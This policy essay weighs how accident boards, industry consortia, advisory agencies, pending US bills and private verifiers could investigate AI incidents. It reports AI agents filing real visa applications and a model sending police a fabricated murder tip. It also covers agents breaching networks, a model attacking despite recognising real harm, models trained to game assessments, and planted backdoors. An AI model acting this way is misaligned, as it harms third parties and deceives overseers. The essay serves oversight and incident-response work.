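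NASA removes names from pilots' reports before publishing them, which keeps the pilots anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and a report of 1,200 agents sharing a message board would have identified OpenAI to anyone in the industry. The agencies could wait until they had several similar cases and publish the pattern, but the delay would weaken the warning. For urgent dangers, it would be better to accept that competitors will guess the source.

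Companies also have legal reasons to say little. The main law that protects them when they report, the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat data, covers information about threats to computer systems. The category of control incidents that the agencies created is broader, so a control incident that is not also a cybersecurity incident may well fall outside the law's protection.

Some information reaches the public anyway. In September OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). This suggests a company can describe many such events without helping attackers much. But OpenAI chose which incidents to describe and how to classify them, and outsiders cannot compare its figures with a rival's unless both companies use the same categories.

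The NSA has its own reasons for secrecy. It advises companies on security but also breaks into foreign computers, so it can gain from a flaw others don't know about. It reportedly kept one Windows flaw to itself for more than five years. In 2017 somebody leaked its tool for exploiting that flaw, and other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. A report explaining how AI agents found a hidden way out of a well-guarded network would interest both the NSA staff who defend networks and those who break into them.

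### A government with several interests

Michael, who is designing the White House's reporting process, has also vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The threat is credible because the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July.

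The same month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government gets access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, argues that the result is licensing in practice.

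Early access is useful because it lets officials test a model before the public can use it. But it might not have covered the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI did not plan to release it. Early access also gives developers a reason not to volunteer near misses from testing, because the government receiving the report may be deciding whether their next model can go on sale and could use the report to justify a delay.

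This kind of pressure probably leads companies to report incidents that outsiders are likely to discover, because a company caught hiding one would be in serious trouble. It is much less likely to lead them to report near misses that only their own staff have seen.

The government is also a customer of AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later fell out with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted on military use. A supplier in a dispute with the Pentagon may hesitate to send a Pentagon official a frank account of its failures. Another of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. He would have to keep what companies tell the task force separate from those investigations.

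NIST's conflict of interest is milder. Its AI centre tests models and helped to write the October practices, but the centre's name now includes "Advancing Innovation", and it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. Britain also combines testing with promotion, having set up its AI Security Institute inside the department responsible for growing the technology sector.

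The FAA once had a similar double role, since the law required it to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. In 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board, Congress removed the duty to promote aviation.

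## How do the three models compare, and how could they be combined?

Accident boards, industry consortia and government advisory systems each do part of the work needed after an AI incident. The table compares them, using the NTSB, W3C and CISA as the main examples.

| | Accident board | Industry consortium | Government advisory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The President nominates members and the Senate confirms them | Members elect most of the leadership | The President nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice |
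| Funding | Congress, about $145 million a year | Mostly membership fees | Congress |
| Trigger | Any civil aircraft accident, and selected cases elsewhere | A proposal for a new standard | A report of a flaw or an attack |
| Power to compel evidence | Subpoenas and access to the site | None | Little, until the 2022 reporting law takes effect |
| Speed | Weeks for urgent advice, about 20 months for a major report | Often years | Hours or days |
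| Publication | Findings and most of the evidence | Standards and the reasons for contested decisions | Public alerts and some restricted notices |
| Binding force | None, though the Secretary of Transportation must reply | None, unless a law or contract adopts the standard | Binds federal civilian agencies only |
| International reach | A treaty decides which country leads | Worldwide, through products sold everywhere | Anyone can use the advice, but orders stop at US agencies |
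| Main way of failing | A regulator refuses an expensive remedy | Members avoid rules that would cost them money | People receive the warning and do not act on it |

### The hard choices

Whoever appoints a body's members has some power over them. A consortium's leaders depend on the companies that elect them and pay the fees, and the President can now dismiss NTSB members without giving a reason. Congress probably cannot protect the members of a new AI board any better, but it can protect their work by passing a law that requires the board to open certain cases and publish the facts by a deadline, whoever its members are.

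Congress could also place the body outside the President's control. It put the 9/11 Commission in the legislative branch, gave it subpoena power, and let congressional leaders choose nine of its ten members. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) cites that commission as a precedent for one on AI, which would work out the government's role, include AI developers among its members, and issue a first report within six months. A permanent version that investigated incidents would have to exclude developers and have its own technical staff. Members chosen by party leaders might also split along party lines over a company with allies in one party.

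Subpoenas help most against a company that refuses to talk, but the threat of one can make a willing company more guarded. The 2023 draft bill for the Cyber Safety Review Board offered a good compromise by making subpoenas a last resort and legally protecting only what a company handed over willingly. This should suit AI developers, who cooperated up to a point in 2026 and fell short mainly by leaving things out.

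International cases are harder. Under the aviation treaty, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, because the wreckage is there. When agents breached an Australian government health portal in June, the victim was in Australia, but most of the useful evidence was presumably in OpenAI's records in the United States. The developer's country should therefore probably lead AI investigations, as long as the victim's country can send investigators and see the evidence. No treaty provides for this, and the developer's government would be investigating one of its own most valuable companies, which is a good reason to give the victim's country a right to publish its disagreements.

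### One case in three institutions

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one model had sent the State Department 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the applications were incomplete and that practice environments had failed to load beforehand.

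The other case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip through the form. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's explanation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam, and the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false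 tip* (2026).

Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September. Earlier that month, it had said that its wider search of transcripts, which covered many tests unrelated to hacking, found nothing else as serious as its four hacking incidents. By then its models had already sent the false tip and all 20 visa forms. The statement may still have been accurate, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the later discoveries as much less severe. But a search for break-ins can easily miss an agent filling in a form that is open to anyone.

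Other developers could read Anthropic's account on 9 October, a week or two after the discovery. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it normally would. The three models have to improve on that speed and level of detail. None of the institutions below handled the case, so any claim about what they would have known or done is an inference from their powers and past conduct.

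An accident board would have learned of the incidents in late September at the earliest, and only if a law required Anthropic to report them. It might then have declined the case, because the visa forms injured nobody and using a public form is not breaking into a system. Anthropic's report also describes a model exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which would have been more likely to meet a board's trigger for an investigation. If it had, the board could have examined the visa forms and the tip as part of the same pattern.

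If the board had taken the case, it could have demanded the transcripts, the instructions and the set-up of the practice environments. It could have asked whether the September search had missed the forms or had found them and ranked them too low to mention. It could also have put the same questions to OpenAI and Google, which Anthropic had no power to do.

The board could also have rerun the tasks to find out whether the models realised the websites were real. Anthropic had tried something similar after one of its hacking incidents, editing a transcript so that Claude Mythos 5 had less reason to think it was in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. If a model still filed visa forms when it had less reason to think the websites were simulated, a clearer label on the test would probably not be enough to stop it.

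At the NTSB's pace, the board might have sent other developers urgent advice in November, a month after Anthropic's own account, and a full report in about May 2028. The report would have been much more informative, but Anthropic would probably have replaced the models long before then.

An industry channel could have been faster, since Anthropic could have warned the other members of the Frontier Model Forum within days of the discovery. But Anthropic had no duty to do so, and the forum could not have demanded anything from it. An unwanted form also hardly fits the forum's categories of vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Neither the State Department nor the Philadelphia police could have learned anything from the channel, since it serves only the developers.

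A web standard might have helped them more than any warning. An IETF group is working on a signature that automated visitors could use to prove to a website who operates them. If Anthropic's agents had carried one in May and the State Department had checked for it, the department could have spotted the first application and written to Anthropic that week. The developer would have to add the signature somewhere the agent could not remove it, because a model that poses as a murder witness might also pose as an ordinary visitor.

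CISA would probably have given other developers the earliest useful warning. If Anthropic had told it in late September, CISA could have advised developers within a day or two to check what their agents do when a practice website fails to load. It could also have ordered federal civilian agencies to search their records for similar forms. But it could only have advised the Philadelphia police, not ordered them to act, and it could not have made Anthropic hand over any transcripts. Its warning would have described the danger without explaining why the models behaved as they did.

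The White House task force heard from Anthropic and told AI companies that notification was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues point out that it did not specify a penalty. The task force also expected full transparency towards the public, while some affected organisations wanted to stay anonymous. An experienced advisory agency would have procedures for that conflict, such as publishing the method at once and letting the victims decide whether to be named.

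None of these institutions would have done much to shorten the longest delay, the roughly four months in which the first visa form went unnoticed. Anthropic then took a week or two to report what it had found. Better monitoring by Anthropic, or signatures that websites could check, might have saved months, compared with the days that a stricter reporting deadline could have saved.

### How the parts could fit together

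Aviation already links an investigator, a standards body and a regulator. After the Washington collision, the NTSB addressed some of its recommendations to the standards body RTCA, and the FAA often builds RTCA's standards into its own requirements.

A similar arrangement for AI could have dealt with the visa forms as follows:

1. Anthropic reports the forms to an advisory agency, which warns developers and website owners within days.
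2. An accident board receives the same report and investigates. It recommends that agents under test should have no way to submit anything to a live website.
3. A standards body turns the recommendation into a test, in which assessors make the practice website fail many times and count how often an agent reaches the real one.
4. A regulator or a large customer requires developers to pass the test.

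The first handover can fail because the warning goes to the wrong people. Anthropic says all four of its hacking incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, and that a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. A warning sent only to frontier developers might not reach such a partner, which could repeat the mistake for another customer. Developers should therefore have to name the suppliers involved when they report an incident. The agency also needs a deadline for deciding whether to warn others, because a cautious official may otherwise wait for certainty.

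Once the warning is out, everyone involved has a reason to move on without investigating further. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the October discoveries. That was sensible, but quick repairs change the conditions investigators need to study. Whenever an incident is reported, the developer should have to preserve the original set-up. A board with limited staff will still decline to investigate most incidents that harmed nobody. It could review those reports together every few months to look for patterns that no single report would justify investigating.

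The next handover depends on how the board words its advice. A standards body cannot turn "improve safety culture" into a test, while an instruction to block one type of web request may be out of date before the standard is finished. The board should specify the result it wants and let engineers work out how to achieve it. Engineers from the affected companies may then weaken the test or leave it pending for years. W3C's rules would help, because anyone can file a Formal Objection and get a reasoned public answer. An accident board could file one when a draft no longer did what the board had recommended.

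Somebody must then require the test. The United States has no regulator for frontier models, so a customer will probably have to do it first. The federal government could write the test into its contracts, much as FedRAMP told cloud providers to follow CISA's rules on repairing flaws. A contract can cover how a company tests its unreleased models as well as the product it sells. But officials may waive the requirement for a model they badly want, and it would not apply to developers that don't sell to the government.

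Developers may also train their models to pass the assessment. If every assessment uses the same broken visa website, a model can learn to stop on that site but carry on elsewhere. Assessors would need new versions of the test, and the board would need to hear about incidents at companies that had passed it. Otherwise nobody would know whether the standard worked. Even if every handover went well, writing the standard could take a year or more, and until then other developers would have only the first warning to rely on.

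### What Congress is considering

Most proposals in Congress contain one or two of these parts. The House plans of November 2026 included the ROOT CAUSE Act and a select committee that Democrats were preparing in case they won the chamber.

| Proposal | Status | Who would investigate | Who would set standards | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, released 4 June | Private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models | A Commerce Department centre, with other agencies and experts | Blocks state laws on AI development for three years |
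| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, 23 July | Nobody with power to demand evidence | A new Commerce Department office | Replaces state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House, 23 July | No new investigator reported | CISA, for shutdowns | No change reported |
| Senator Markey's bill | Introduced in the Senate, September | An independent board with subpoena power | No new body reported | No change reported |
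| ROOT CAUSE Act | Introduced in the House, 17 November | A board inside CISA | No new body reported | No change reported |
| House select committee | Planned before the November elections | Members of Congress, with subpoena power | Nobody | A committee cannot change it |

Pending bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. In late October, Baird said Congress and the President were far from agreeing on what the government should do. The select committee would be the easiest to create, because the House doesn't need the Senate or the President to do it. It could demand OpenAI's records early in the year. But it would end with that Congress unless the next House renewed it, and its members would also have to think about elections.

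The FRONTIER Act has the best reporting duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took the bill from the core of their longer Great American AI Act. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls, or a loss of control, even if no harm followed. An escape from a sandbox would probably count. The visa forms might not, because the bill does not define loss of control and a company could argue that it never lost control of an agent that was filling in a form.

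Nobody would have the power to follow up those reports. The bill requires them to include little more than a date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The Commerce office could write rules requiring more detail, but it could not subpoena documents or testimony. The FRONTIER Act also drops the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so it would not stop employers from dismissing employees who use the confidential reporting channel.

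A board like Markey's would supply the missing investigators, so the two bills would work better together. Congress would still have to require the Commerce office to pass its reports to the board. Restoring the earlier draft's whistleblower protections would also help, as would its extension of the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the extension would run through fiscal year 2035, which would end the repeated short renewals.

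Other combinations would cause trouble. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day. CISA, part of that department, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. If Congress also passed the ROOT CAUSE Act, CISA would host the accident investigators too. Engineers would then have to be frank with a board whose parent agency had written the rules for shutting down their employer's product.

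The FRONTIER Act gives its own emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would make this the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Lawmakers introduced the two bills on the same day, and Congress could not sensibly pass both without deciding which department was in charge.

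State law is the most disputed part. Trahan's office said the Great American AI Act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, objected that the draft would turn the current minimum into "a federal ceiling".

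There is a good case for a single federal place to send reports. Developers would file once, and officials could compare incidents that now go to different states or to nobody. But the FRONTIER Act would remove the state duties without creating a federal investigator. California's Attorney General might also lose the transparency rules that could support a case like the one against OpenAI. The bill has no fallback if a court strikes down the federal duties, so companies could end up with no federal or state reporting rules. It would be safer to keep the state laws until a federal board is working.

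### Should the government license private verifiers?

Both of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals rely on independent verification organisations, private companies that the government would license to examine frontier models. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the largest developers, about five companies, would have to hire one for continuous assessment.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who helped to develop the idea, argues for it in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She writes that state transparency laws make developers publish their safety plans but leave them "grading their own homework". A verifier would test the model itself, somewhat like a crash test for a car, and the government would decide how much risk was acceptable. Under the Great American AI Act, verifiers would report to the Commerce Department's AI centre at least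 twice a year. An attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous.

Hadfield answers people who would rather fund government testers by arguing that the tests do not exist yet. Nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a model safe, and the methods will have to change as models improve. She thinks a market for verification would attract money and talent to research on testing, which now depends on a few small groups such as METR that have to negotiate their access. Her argument is strong because government agencies struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and several competing verifiers may find problems that one official test would miss.

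The trouble is that the developer hires the verifier. The French company PIP sold breast implants around the world with approval from TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier that it paid to inspect its quality controls. In 2010 French officials discovered that PIP had been filling the implants with cheap industrial silicone. The certifier had announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The European Commission later called for unannounced inspections.

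AI verifiers would face worse pressure, since they would have only about five customers. A verifier that failed an important model could lose a large share of its income, and competing verifiers would notice. The FRONTIER Act orders the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether the verification industry remains independent. These reports may reveal a problem without preventing it. It would be better for the Commerce Department to assign a verifier to each developer, pay it from a common fund and move it to another developer every few years.

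Licensing also needs officials who can tell a good verifier from a bad one. If the government lacks the knowledge to write the tests, it may also lack the knowledge to judge them. It could partly address this by planting a known fault in a model and seeing which verifiers found it. Researchers can already plant such faults, as Anthropic showed when it trained models to write insecure code if the prompt stated a particular year. But a verifier that found the planted fault might still miss one that nobody had planted.

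Verifiers could be very useful after an incident because they would already have access to the developer's systems, could preserve evidence on the first day and would know how the model had behaved before. But they should not lead the investigation, because they might have to explain why they had passed the model a few months earlier. An accident board could treat the verifier as the NTSB treats an aircraft's manufacturer, using its records and its experts' help but giving it no part in deciding the cause.
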